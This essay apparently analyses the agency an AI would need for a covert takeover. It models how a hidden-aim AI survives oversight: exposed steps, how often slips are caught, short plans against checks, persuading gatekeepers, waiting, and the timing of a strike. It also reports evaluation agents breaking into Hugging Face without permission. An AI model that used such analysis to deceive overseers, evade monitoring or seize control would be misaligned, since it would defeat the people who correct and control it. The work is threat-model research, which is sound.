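In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the paper's measure of incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, has little to do with coherence in the usual sense. He gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is incoherent, but it makes so few errors that it could be extremely good at pursuing a goal. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent under this measure.

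In the comments, one of the paper's authors conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The same author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The authors revised the blog post and now use "error-incoherence" in the paper, though the abstract in the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* has only "incoherence".

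However, they defended the main argument. In another reply to RobertM, an author argued that a model with tiny bias and larger variance really would be safer, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would be unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time. The author made an exception for models trained toward a bad goal. The paper makes the same exception, because a mistake in the training objective adds to bias and could come to dominate the error as models get better at pursuing what they were trained for.

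In the takeover story, the AI has a large bias from its makers' point of view, since it keeps aiming at something they do not want. It also needs low variance around its own aim. Whether it survives a long secret plan depends on how often it makes a fatal slip, not on the share of its error that comes from variance. An AI with a low share could still make too many mistakes to get through the covert stage, and one with a high share could still take over if its total error is small.

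RobertM also objects that the paper effectively assumes away AIs that pretend to be friendly. The author answered that a deceptive AI would consistently produce an outcome people did not want, so its failures would show up as bias. That holds if the AI acts on its aim in most measured runs. But an AI that behaved well throughout its tests would have no errors to divide between bias and variance, and one that followed a hidden aim in one run out of ten would have 90% error-incoherence, like the model in the last row of the table.

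RobertM and the author also disagree about how model size affects coherence. RobertM says that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. The author replies that incoherence increases with intelligence in two of the paper's three main comparisons, and that size does not consistently make errors more coherent. Those two comparisons are the opinion survey and the toy optimizer, so RobertM and the author disagree less than it seems about real language models, where the results are mixed.

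One commenter partly defended the paper. If models became generally skillful before they acquired the right aims, their failures should consistently serve the wrong aim, so scattered failures are some evidence against this order of events. The commenter still thinks the paper's evidence about much more capable AIs is extremely weak, and both judgments seem fair.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the finding about long reasoning. A short argument may justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long one may justify several. Longer reasoning would then produce more varied mistakes because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The hot mess paper's comparison of long and short responses to the same question cannot rule this out.

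*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes three causes of incoherence. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The author expects the first cause to be the most common in long tasks, and proposes testing this by repeating the forgotten information just before the agent decides. If this fixed most failures, better notes might make agents much steadier without changing what they aim for. The errors of 2025 would then be weak evidence about the agents of a few years later.

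### Later evidence about consistent errors

The researchers ran their experiments in summer 2025, well before models such as Claude Mythos Preview, and no one seems to have published a repeat on newer models. Related work, however, suggests that reasoning can make errors more consistent.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) samples a model's answers repeatedly, as Hägele and colleagues did, and reports that reasoning makes its errors more consistent. It cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, in which errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples did not become less common in larger models. The paper's result and that of Hägele and colleagues could both be right, since training a model to reason might concentrate its mistakes on fewer answers even if its longest arguments are still less consistent than its shorter ones.

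Agents can also be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by several models. In 61 cases on hard tasks, a model took nearly the same steps each time, and its answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. The researchers think that about 70% of those 52 were real mistakes rather than scoring artifacts.

A model can make the same error consistently without pursuing a goal, just as a student can always misspell "necessary" the same way without trying to achieve anything by it. To show that a consistent error served a goal, researchers would have to change the circumstances and find that the model reached the same result another way.

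### The weakest premise

Premise 4, the step from consistent preferences to one distant goal, is the weakest. Soares gives a good reason to expect capable AIs to finish what they start, and training probably removes preferences that waste resources. Neither point shows that an AI would want the same thing from one task to the next.

An experiment could make this step much stronger. Researchers would give many fresh copies of a model unrelated long tasks, such as fixing a program, planning a budget and writing a report. Each task would include a chance to bring about some result that nobody had asked for. Pursuing it would slightly harm the copy's work on the task, and the benefit would come long after the task ended. If the copies kept choosing the same result by different means, the model would have an aim that outlasted its tasks. If newer and more capable models did this more often, that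 would be direct evidence that capability brings the kind of agency that covert preparation needs.

The researchers would not need to know the right answer in advance, because variance measures only how much the runs differ from one another. Goal-drift experiments cannot replace this experiment, because in them researchers give the model its goal and test whether it keeps it.

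## Covert preparation

An AI in Bostrom's third stage wants something that people would stop it from getting, and they still can. A mistake that would set a research project back a few hours can therefore end the AI's plan. This makes covert preparation the most demanding stage so far, but the demand varies across its four jobs: forming a plan, appearing cooperative, gaining access and resources, and waiting.

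### Four jobs

| Job | Planning horizon | Goal persistence | Strategic modeling of humans | Pattern of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a plan | Very long: to the end of the takeover and beyond | Low: planning may take only hours | High: the AI must predict how people will react to each part | Concentrated |
| Appear cooperative | Long: a later prize must outweigh anything the AI could gain now by dropping the act | High | High wherever people might learn about its aim, low elsewhere | Sustained |
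| Gain access and resources | Moderate: the weeks or months until a resource becomes useful | Moderate: the AI must not start to treat resources as the aim | Very high at a few moments, such as persuading one gatekeeper | Mostly concentrated |
| Wait | Very long | Very high | Low, apart from noticing changes in how people supervise it | Sustained |

Forming a plan requires a great deal of foresight, because the AI has to weigh results that may be years away. It could still finish in an afternoon, just as an army's staff can plan a year-long campaign in a week. Care at later stages can't rescue a plan that was hopeless from the start.

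The AI has to appear cooperative for a long time. How hard this is depends on how often its real aim would make it act differently from a cooperative AI. An employee who secretly plans to start a rival company can do her job honestly on most days, and needs to be careful only when a colleague asks about her future or when she does something for the new company. A con man posing as a doctor has to seem medically competent to every patient he sees.

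An AI whose everyday work does not conflict with its aim is more like the employee. It can write good code and give honest answers, and it needs special care only at steps where its behavior could show people that it wants something else. It still has to recognize these steps among thousands of harmless ones, so it can never stop paying attention entirely.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes a single deceptive signal from sustained deception. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that does not match the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender or could do so. For example, an AI sends one deceptive signal if it tells an engineer that a test has finished when it has not, and the engineer then approves a step that the AI wants. Deception is "sustained" if the receiver's beliefs keep departing from reality over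 many steps in ways that benefit the sender. The AI's programmers must hold a false belief for the whole covert stage, whereas a gatekeeper may need to hold one for only a few minutes.

The survey also lists three abilities that deception requires: perceiving the world and oneself, planning, and performing the deceptive acts. The first two overlap with strategic modeling and planning horizon. Goal persistence is not on the list, although a system would seem to need it to deliberately mislead the same people for years. However, the survey's definition of deception does not require intention, so a system could also meet it through habits that happened to mislead people in its favor.

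Gaining access can depend on a single conversation with a gatekeeper, and the AI needs an excellent model of that person for perhaps ten minutes. To keep that access, the AI must be more consistently careful, since anyone who later checks the records might discover it.

Waiting requires the AI to care about long-term outcomes, even though it mostly does nothing unusual in the meantime. An AI that cared only about the next month would have no reason to give up a small gain today for the sake of a takeover in five years.

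### The treacherous turn

In chapter 8 of his book, Bostrom explains why an AI's good record may reveal little about its aims. Before a "treacherous turn", the AI becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation, forms a "singleton" (a single power that controls the world), and begins to reshape the world according to its final values. People who had watched the AI for years would have learned that making it smarter made it safer. This lesson would fail just when they most relied on it, because an AI that is already smart becomes more dangerous as it gets smarter.

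LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons an AI with its own aims might behave well while it is weak. It may get more of what it wants by trading and cooperating than by fighting, or it may want to seem friendly so that its programmers don't shut it down or change its goals.

An AI might cooperate with its programmers because it benefits from cooperating or because it fears they will shut it down. If it cooperates for the benefits, it need not hide anything, just as most people know that a shopkeeper is polite partly because he wants their money and buy from him anyway. If it fears its programmers, it must predict what they will conclude from its behavior. The two reasons can also stop applying at different times, since an AI might become able to prevent people from shutting it down long before it could take what it wanted by force.

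Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, since an AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its programmers to replace it with a slightly different system that had a similar goal. It might even welcome a shutdown that made them trust the next system more. To choose this plan, the AI would need to plan beyond its own existence and predict accurately what the programmers would conclude and build. But it would need little persistence, because its successor would carry out the rest of the plan.

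Some of Bostrom's critics object that the good behavior of today's language models is clearly not part of a plan to gather strength, so it should count as evidence that people can build AIs that do what they want. That seems right for current models, most of which are probably poor at sustaining such a plan. But good behavior becomes weaker evidence as models get better at predicting what their developers look for.

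In *Superintelligence*, a review that shares its title with Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests studying AIs below human level to learn under what conditions agents tend to turn and whether their relationship with their creators matters. This is a good suggestion, but experiments with weak AIs would mainly reveal turns by AIs that misjudge their own strength, because an AI that judged it correctly would keep cooperating throughout.

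### A turn that the AI did not plan

Bostrom also describes an AI that turns without having planned to. Its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only in ordinary ways, by giving helpful answers and making money. It does this better as it becomes more capable, and then works out that it could achieve its goal more fully by putting electrodes into the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain.

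Until the idea of a takeover occurs to it, the AI has nothing to hide. It doesn't need patience or a model of what its overseers suspect, and it would pass tests of its honesty. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage by then, there is no covert stage. If not, it might hide the idea until nobody can resist.

The AI may have a good reason not to think about overpowering its sponsor until it could succeed. No real system can consider every possible plan, and a weak AI would be wasting its time on this one.

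How long the AI has to hide therefore depends on two dates:

time spent hiding = date when the AI is strong enough − date when it first has something to hide

If an AI becomes strong enough to take over before its aims conflict with what people want, it doesn't have to hide. Suppose it will be strong enough in 24 months and takes 400 exposed steps a month, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal slip. If it has a hostile aim from the start, it takes 9,600 exposed steps and has about a 38% chance of getting through. If its aim first conflicts with what people want in month 23, it takes only 400 and has a 96% chance. An AI that becomes hostile late therefore needs much less agency than one that is hostile from the start, and people have much less time to notice.

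Richard Loosemore, whose view Goertzel discusses at length in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), doubts that a capable AI could make this kind of turn. He argues that an AI that carried out the electrode plan, knowing it contradicted everything people meant by happiness, should have behaved just as absurdly before. For example, it might have written a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. Its makers would have noticed, and it could not have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

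This is a good argument against an AI whose planning is broken, but Bostrom's AI isn't broken. Its goal is the sponsor's happiness, and while it is weak, the intended behavior is the best way to achieve that goal. It would pass the test with the blocks for the same reason that it would later choose the electrodes. To find the problem early, its makers would have to ask what it would do with powers it did not yet have, and get a true answer.

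### The sordid stumble

The opposite of a treacherous turn is a "sordid stumble", in which a weak AI shows its aims while people can still correct it. LessWrong connects the term with a scenario from Goertzel.

In his essay, Goertzel argues that a system with limited resources can learn to have human values much more easily than it can learn to fake them, because human values form a complicated network and a long series of lies quickly becomes hard to manage. He adds that people who live for a long time in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. On this view, most AIs that people raise carefully would have no hostile aim to hide. An AI that did have one would need to fake human values, and would probably do it badly at first.

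His claim requires that the AI grow from below human level to human level while people consistently teach it human values in real situations, and that it have little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. He allows that the claim may hold for some designs and not others. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, the journal version, describes the claim as "semi-formalized".

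The reply on LessWrong is that many different tasks reward an AI for being more capable, while relatively few reward it for having exactly the same goals as a human. Training on code, mathematics and business problems would make an AI better at deception along with everything else, but would do much less to correct its aims. Which outcome is more likely depends on how common deception is, how fragile human values are, and whether it is easier to train reliable capabilities than reliable aims.

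Another reply is that the AI must learn a great deal about human values anyway, because a good assistant has to know what people would find rude, unfair or dangerous. Once it knows this, it can fake good values just by deciding when to act on them, which may be much easier than Goertzel suggests. His argument is stronger on the computation needed to keep up the deception. An AI that asked itself before every action whether the action might give it away would use computing power that an honest AI could devote to the task, and training for efficiency might remove the habit or the aim behind it.

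A stumble also helps only if people recognize it. If an AI gives a false account of what it did, its developers may take this for an ordinary error, since those are common. They may then retrain the AI until they no longer see false accounts, which could make it honest or teach it to give more convincing false ones. *AI Deception* compares such countermeasures to an evolutionary pressure that favors harder-to-detect deception.

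How reassuring an AI's clean record is depends on how likely the AI would be to have given itself away by now if it had a hidden aim. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that it has one, and that an honest AI never seems to stumble. If an AI with a hidden aim would have had a 90% chance of giving itself away, a clean record lowers their estimate to about 1%. If that chance was only 20%, their estimate falls only to about 8%. People who expect sordid stumbles can therefore take much more comfort from a clean record than people who expect treacherous turns, even if they have watched the same AI do the same things.

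### How often people notice slips

Only exposed steps count in the survival formula for covert preparation. The table shows how much survival depends on whether people notice slips and act on them, if the AI slips at one exposed step in a thousand.

| Chance that a slip is fatal (s) | Survival over 10,000 exposed steps | Survival over 100 exposed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 90% | 99.9% |
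| 10% | 37% | 99% |
| 50% | Less than 1% | 95% |

The AI is equally careful in every row. With 10,000 exposed steps, it makes about ten slips, and the plan's survival depends on whether someone reads the records and takes them seriously. When slips are rare, doubling the chance that a slip ends the plan roughly squares the plan's chance of survival, so a 90% chance falls to about 81% and a 37% chance falls to about 14%.

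If many people use the AI, there may be very many exposed steps. If a million conversations touch on something the AI would rather hide, it could make a fatal slip only about once in 9.5 million conversations to have a 90% chance of getting through all of them. An AI that only a few engineers use could be far less careful, though those engineers might know it much better and notice more.

A capable planner can reduce the risk by choosing a different plan. Suppose it can choose between a long plan with 10,000 easy but exposed steps, where it slips at one step in a thousand, and a short plan with three difficult steps, each with an 85% chance of success. The short plan works about 61% of the time, so the long plan is safer only if people catch fewer than about 5% of slips.

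A less capable planner that succeeded at each difficult step only half the time would have a 12.5% chance of succeeding with the short plan. It would do better with the long plan unless people caught more than about 21% of its slips. Skill at difficult steps therefore makes a short plan more attractive, and close supervision gives a skilled planner more reason to choose one.

The length of the plan changes the kind of agency this stage requires. A long plan requires steady attention and an aim that holds through thousands of small decisions, while a short one requires excellent judgment about a few people and situations. With a short plan, the AI can be rather unreliable the rest of the time, as long as its ordinary mistakes don't reveal its aim. Bostrom's superintelligence would presumably look for a short plan. Whether it could find one depends on how many independent checks its makers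 had set up, since each check adds a step to the plan.

### Goal drift in a trading game

Researchers can't safely test whether an AI would keep to a takeover plan, but they can test whether it keeps to a goal they give it. Arike and colleagues (2025) built a simulation in which a language model manages a hedge fund's investments, with standing instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions. The two goals conflict, so the model has to favor one whenever it invests. They found that several models drifted from their assigned goal over long runs. They identified the main cause as pattern-matching, in which a model continues whatever behavior its record contains.

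Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. During the simulation, the models received news, market data and messages that pushed them toward the other aim. For example, a pension trustee complained to a fund with environmental restrictions about its low returns, and a scientist warned a profit-seeking fund about polluted groundwater. Models that gave in received praise.

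They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) / total budget

If a model has invested its whole budget, drift is the share in the wrong stocks. A model whose goal is profit has a drift of 0.25 if it holds $75 million in profitable stocks and $25 million in green ones. The score depends on the fund's current state, so it can return to zero if the model corrects its mistakes.

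Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment with ten random sets of stocks and messages. Over 30 steps under pressure, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the models, drifted. Apart from small fluctuations, drift stayed at zero for the other models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but the reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini often identified the right goal and failed to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued it.

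A further experiment comes closer to covert preparation, which consists almost entirely of intermediate aims. If an AI gathers money for a takeover but gradually comes to want the money for its own sake, it has stopped preparing for the takeover. Menon and colleagues told the models to reduce emissions first, as an intermediate aim, and to return to pursuing profit once they had passed a certain threshold. The models had to notice for themselves when they had passed it. The newer models consistently did, and most of them then drifted only a little.

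They did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after it should have returned to pursuing profit. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps. The others understood the goal and typically put new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the green stocks they had inherited from GPT-4o-mini.

In a third experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the instructed goal from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. The standard versions of Qwen and Claude consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude switched immediately. A takeover plan would require a model to keep pursuing an earlier goal after its official one has changed, but the models that kept pursuing profit may have been copying their own past behavior, and some may not have detected the change.

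How closely a model follows its standing instructions does not explain the pattern well. When Menon and colleagues gave models standing instructions to pursue profit and then had a user ask for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing instructions in every run. Qwen followed them next most often, although it drifted easily in other experiments. Gemini usually followed the user, even though it had resisted drift better than Qwen.

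The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen kept drifting noticeably in the version with constant pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made the goal easier to follow, but differences in run length or the models' own values could also contribute.

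These experiments are much too short to show that a model could get through a covert stage. Even if a model never drifted in ten runs of 30 steps, and the steps were independent, its true rate of drift could still be as high as about 1% per step. At that rate, it would have almost no chance of getting through 1,000 steps without drifting. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and they chose between only two options at a time, usually with a clear right answer.

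The finding about inherited drift is more informative, because a long covert plan would probably be handed from copy to copy many times. Suppose each handover has a 1% chance of introducing drift. If later copies always inherit it, only about 37% of such chains will still be on course after 100 handovers. If each copy corrects inherited drift 90% of the time, about 99% of chains will be on course at any moment. Correcting drift can therefore matter more than avoiding it, though a copy that drifted at a step others could observe might give the plan away before the next copy could correct the drift.

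Menon and colleagues think that agents' tendency to drift from their goals over long periods currently limits the risk of deception and manipulation, and that an agent that drifts very little might also be harder to correct. A developer who makes an agent more reliable at its assigned work may also remove one obstacle to a secret plan.

### Persuading people

When access depends on one person, the most direct evidence is about persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Current systems therefore seem to have at least part of the social skill that Bostrom's AI uses on its gatekeepers.

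An AI can be more persuasive on average and still fail to persuade a particular person. A fundraiser can approach thousands of people and accept that most will refuse. An AI that needs one gatekeeper's help may have no one else to ask, and a gatekeeper whose job is to refuse such requests is harder to persuade than someone deciding whether to give to charity.

A fundraiser also loses little when someone refuses, but an AI seeking forbidden help could be reported. Suppose it could ask one person after another, that each had a 6% chance of agreeing, and that one in ten of those who refused would report it. It would find a helper before being reported only about 39% of the time. With a 50% chance of agreement, it would succeed about 91% of the time. An AI that could predict who would agree, and ask only that person, would do better than one that was merely good at arguing. The covert stage therefore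 requires strategic modeling even when it is decided by a single conversation.

Persuasion is also only part of strategic modeling. The donation result doesn't measure how well an AI predicts what people will infer when the AI isn't asking them for anything.

Unauthorized access doesn't necessarily require a long-term aim either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and hundreds of them cooperated without permission. METR investigated and judged that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them.

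### Waiting

In the least active form of covert preparation, an AI would do only honest work until people had given it enough responsibility, and then act. Before then, it would take no steps that could expose it. This strategy depends almost entirely on the AI's planning horizon and goal persistence.

IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* takes this idea furthest. According to the article, writing on AI risk concentrates on systems that improve themselves quickly and strike soon afterward, and overlooks how a digital being that does not die could benefit from patience. Such a being could plan over periods that people rarely consider.

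The AI would have to value the distant future almost as much as the present. If it valued results 1% less for each year of delay, a takeover in 20 years would be worth about 82% as much to it as one today. If it valued them 1% less for each day, the takeover would be worth practically nothing, even if the prize were enormous.

The AI's aim would also have to last through the preparation, even though people routinely replace AI models with newer ones. If the aim had an 80% chance of surviving each year's replacement or retraining, it would have only about a 1% chance of surviving 20 years. An AI that controlled its own hardware could avoid this, but it would first have to get the hardware, which would probably require some steps that people could detect.

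An AI that holds on to its aim may also be at a disadvantage against competitors. Goertzel argues that the winners of a struggle between powerful AIs would probably be those willing to build the strongest possible successors, whatever those successors wanted. An AI that insisted on passing on its own aim would have fewer designs to choose from. He also expects intelligent systems to revise their goals as they develop, sometimes suddenly, as people do. But some people have kept a secret political or religious commitment for most of their lives, so a long-lasting aim is at least possible in an intelligent mind.

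Waiting therefore carries its own risk, which grows with time instead of with the number of steps. An AI with a 5% chance each month of losing its position or its aim has only a 54% chance of lasting a year. If it could be ready in three months by taking steps with a combined 20% risk of discovery, it would have about a 69% chance of getting there, even with the same monthly risk. An AI that expects people to replace it soon has a reason to hurry, but hurrying makes it easier to catch.

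## Overt implementation and the choice of when to begin it

An AI that hides its aims must at some point decide to stop, and in Bostrom's story this decision begins the overt stage. It is the story's clearest case of a single decision that demands a lot of agency. An AI preparing in secret can often drop a plan that starts to look risky and go back to its ordinary work. But once it openly moves against people, they know what it wants, and they will not trust it again if it fails.

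### Is a takeover worth attempting?

An AI with the agency and motivation to seek power may still decide against it. Carlsmith therefore adds "incentive prerequisites", which require that going rogue also be the AI's best option overall. He illustrates them with an employee who considers stealing about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She would have to flee abroad and live under a false identity, and she thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it.

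| What matters | Carlsmith's term | For the employee | For an AI considering a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | None | About 50% | The chance that nobody can stop the attempt |
| Value of success | Ambition | $10 million, spent in hiding | What it could do with control of the world |
| Dislike of the means | Inhibition | Lying and stealing | Deceiving or harming people, if it minds doing so |
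| Dislike of failure | Failure aversion | Arrest | Shutdown or retraining |
| Best alternative | Non-rogue satisfaction | Her job and salary | Continuing to do its assigned work |

Carlsmith doesn't combine these factors into a formula, but a simple one captures the idea. Let p be the chance of success, A the value of success, I the dislike of the means, F the dislike of failure and S the value of the best alternative. The attempt is worthwhile if

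pA − (1 − p)F − I > S

which means that

p > (S + I + F) / (A + F)

Suppose the employee values a successful theft at 100, her present life at 30, her dislike of lying and stealing at 10 and her dislike of failure at 50. She should steal only if her chance of success is above 60%, so with even odds she stays honest. A pay rise that lifted the value of her present life to 45 would raise the threshold to 70%. Her company could also make the payment system harder to hack. Carlsmith calls the equivalent measures for AIs "motivation control" and "option control", and he thinks writers on alignment give too little attention to combinations of the two.

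When a takeover is almost certain to succeed, the AI can skip most of this calculation. It can ignore the risk of failure, and with many routes to choose from, it can probably find one it doesn't mind taking. It then needs only a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative. Carlsmith argues that the classic literature on AI risk concentrates on this easy case, and that it is much harder to show that an AI would attempt a difficult takeover.

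The AI also needs less judgment in the easy case, where every route works and it can win even if it estimates its chances badly. When its chance of success is close to the threshold, a small error could lead it into an attempt it should have avoided. An accurate estimate requires predicting how people would respond to something that has never happened before.

People have passed up opportunities of this kind. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom suggests it may have been able to use its monopoly to dominate the world. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who recommended launching or threatening a first strike. One of several reasons Bostrom gives for why human organizations hold back is that they value extra resources less as they gain more. A state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much,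 but an agent that valued every square mile equally would be indifferent to the bet.

Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 could do the same to the remaining 25. A single agent doesn't have this problem. People may also refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, and they know that revolutions often disappoint those who start them. Bostrom thinks these restraints might not apply to an AI, so a superintelligence would be more likely than a government to use a decisive advantage. The contrast with governments is weaker for today's language models, since their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, which might give them something like a moral restraint. A group of selfish copies would also have reason to fear one another.

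### When to begin

A simple model can illustrate how an AI's patience and the risk of discovery affect when it begins. Suppose the AI's chance of success after t years of preparation is

p(t) = 1 − e^(−gt)

where g measures how quickly preparation helps. If g is 0.5, the chance is 39% after one year, 63% after two and 92% after five. While the AI waits, people have a constant chance of stopping it, which the model represents by a yearly hazard h. The AI also values later results less, at a yearly discount rate d. On a scale where an immediate and certain takeover is worth 1, an attempt after t years is worth

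V(t) = (1 − e^(−gt)) × e^(−(h + d)t)

Each further day of preparation improves the AI's chances but exposes it to another day's risk and delays the prize. The AI should begin when the benefit of waiting has fallen to equal the cost:

g e^(−gt) = (h + d)(1 − e^(−gt))

Solving for t gives the best time to begin:

t* = (1/g) ln(1 + g/(h + d))

At that moment, the chance of success is g/(g + h + d). In the table, g is always 0.5.

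| AI | Hazard (h) | Discount rate (d) | Time before it begins | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Chance that nobody stops it first and the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 years | 71% | 56% |
| Impatient | 0.1 | 2 | 5 months | 19% | 18% |
| Patient, under closer supervision | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15 months | 45% | 25% |

The impatient AI values a prize a year away at about 14% of the same prize today, so it begins long before it is ready. Closer supervision also makes the patient AI begin sooner, because the AI is then less likely to survive a long wait. Its overall chance of success falls by more than half, and people would probably see a weaker, earlier attempt.

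The dates matter only if the AI prefers the attempt to its best alternative. If a successful takeover is worth 1, the patient AI's plan is worth about 0.43 and the impatient AI's about 0.08. Neither AI would attempt a takeover if it could get half the value of one by cooperating.

An AI that dislikes failure should wait longer before its attempt. If the patient AI dislikes a failed attempt as much as it values a successful one, it should prepare for about 3.9 years, and its attempt would then have an 86% chance of success. The model assumes that the AI loses only the prize if people stop it before the attempt. If discovery during the covert stage were as bad for it as a failed attempt, it would have less reason to wait.

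A patient AI would lose only about 10% of the value of its plan by beginning a year too early, and about 5% by beginning a year too late. Overlooking a defense that makes the attempt hopeless, such as a separate group of people who can cut the power, would be a much worse mistake. If the AI waits too long, it may get another chance to correct its estimate, but it probably won't after openly attacking.

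*AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, summarizes the standard argument that a superintelligence would not try any takeover that people might detect and stop. In the model, an AI that waited for a 99% chance of success would need about nine years of preparation. With a hazard of 0.1, it would have a 40% chance of lasting that long and a 39% chance of succeeding overall, compared with 56% if it began after two and a half years. An AI that people had a reasonable chance of catching might therefore gamble on an attempt that could fail, however intelligent it was.

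The AI's chances might not keep improving. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, which is why advocates of a first strike thought the United States should act soon. An AI in the lead could face the same problem if rival systems or human defenses were improving faster than its preparations. The best time to act would then be right away, even if its chances were poor, unless it preferred not to act at all.

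### Could it wait for decades?

In the IAI article, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a hostile superintelligence might spend decades making people dependent on it. It would work its way into energy grids, telecommunications, finance, healthcare and supply chains, and influence how governments make decisions. By the time it sought open control, people would have lost most of their ability to resist.

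The timing model gives a wait of that length when everything happens slowly. If g, h and d are all a tenth of the patient AI's values, the best wait is ten times as long, about 25 years, and the chance of success is still 71%. But if g stays at 0.5, the AI would already have a 99% chance of success after ten years of preparation, and further waiting would hardly help. It would wait 20 years only if h and d added up to about 0.00002, which is roughly a 1 in 44,000 chance of losing the prize each year, so patience alone doesn't explain a wait of decades.

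Yampolskiy's AI must therefore be gaining something slowly. That could be people's dependence on it, since they take years to replace power stations or stop training doctors to work without a computer. A superintelligence might also be able to seize power in weeks but expect to do so more easily after a decade of growing trust. If people had already let it make most important decisions, it might not have to attack them at all. It could stop following instructions it disliked, and they might no longer know how to run anything without it.

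This kind of takeover would mostly require skill during the covert stage, and little on the day it became public.

### A sudden strike

In the mail-ordered DNA scenario that Bostrom takes from Yudkowsky, a superintelligence designs a tiny machine and orders the materials from commercial laboratories. It then gets one person to put them together through payment, blackmail or deception. This crude machine builds better machines, which build better ones still, until the AI has its own manufacturing equipment and no longer needs people to assemble things for it.

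Bostrom points out that only the design work requires superhuman ability. Criminals find gullible people online every day and persuade them to follow simple instructions, and a human thought of the whole plan, so the AI's strategic modeling could be ordinary. The AI would only have to persuade a sufficiently gullible person with a mailing address, not a trained gatekeeper.

The strike would require little persistence if the machines worked as the AI expected. The AI would also have little need to predict its opponents accurately, because most of them would learn of the attack too late to respond. A large technological lead can therefore replace skill in dealing with people.

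The technology might not be easy to build. According to *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, a post on an online forum, nobody could design a new kind of self-replicating machine that worked the first time, because some of the necessary facts can only be learned by experiment. The AI would need good laboratories, a series of prototypes and time.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that an AI would have to spend some time on physical tests. But it argues that these tests would probably not slow a superintelligence much, since it could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person.

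The disagreement is mostly about how many experiments the AI needs and whether it can run them at the same time. At 10,000 times human speed, an AI could do about 190 years of thinking during a one-week experiment. If it needed 50 such experiments and each depended on the result of the last, the work would still take almost a year. The extra thinking could help it choose better experiments, so it needed fewer, but couldn't shorten a week-long experiment to an hour.

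A year of laboratory work would also move part of the plan back into the covert stage. Deliveries would go astray, someone would have to pay the rent, and the accomplice might become suspicious. A strike that takes minutes may need many months of careful preparation, so its duration is a poor guide to what the whole plan requires.

An AI would also need to keep its computers running after it took over. If it struck before it could run power stations, its computers would stop when it ran out of fuel or maintenance workers. If it had electricity but could not make chips, and 10% of its chips failed each year, it would lose half of them in about six and a half years. Killing or disabling everyone would therefore make sense only for an AI that could replace their work, or that cared about nothing beyond the next few years. Bostrom's AI solves this problem by building its own infrastructure very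 quickly, so his fast strike relies on very advanced manufacturing as well as advanced weapons.

### A long contest

An AI can't simply get rid of people while it still depends on them to run power stations and chip factories. It might instead openly refuse to follow instructions, hold on to some of its hardware and bargain or fight for the rest. People could then respond, and it would have to respond in turn.

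As an illustration, suppose the two sides compete over one thing at a time, such as a data center, a power supplier or a government's support. They start level, and the first side to get ten wins ahead takes control. If the AI wins each round with probability w, its chance of taking control is

1 / (1 + ((1 − w)/w)^10)

| Chance of winning a round (w) | Chance of taking control | Average number of rounds |
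|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 99 |
| 55% | 88% | 76 |
| 60% | 98% | 48 |
| 75% | More than 99.9% | 20 |
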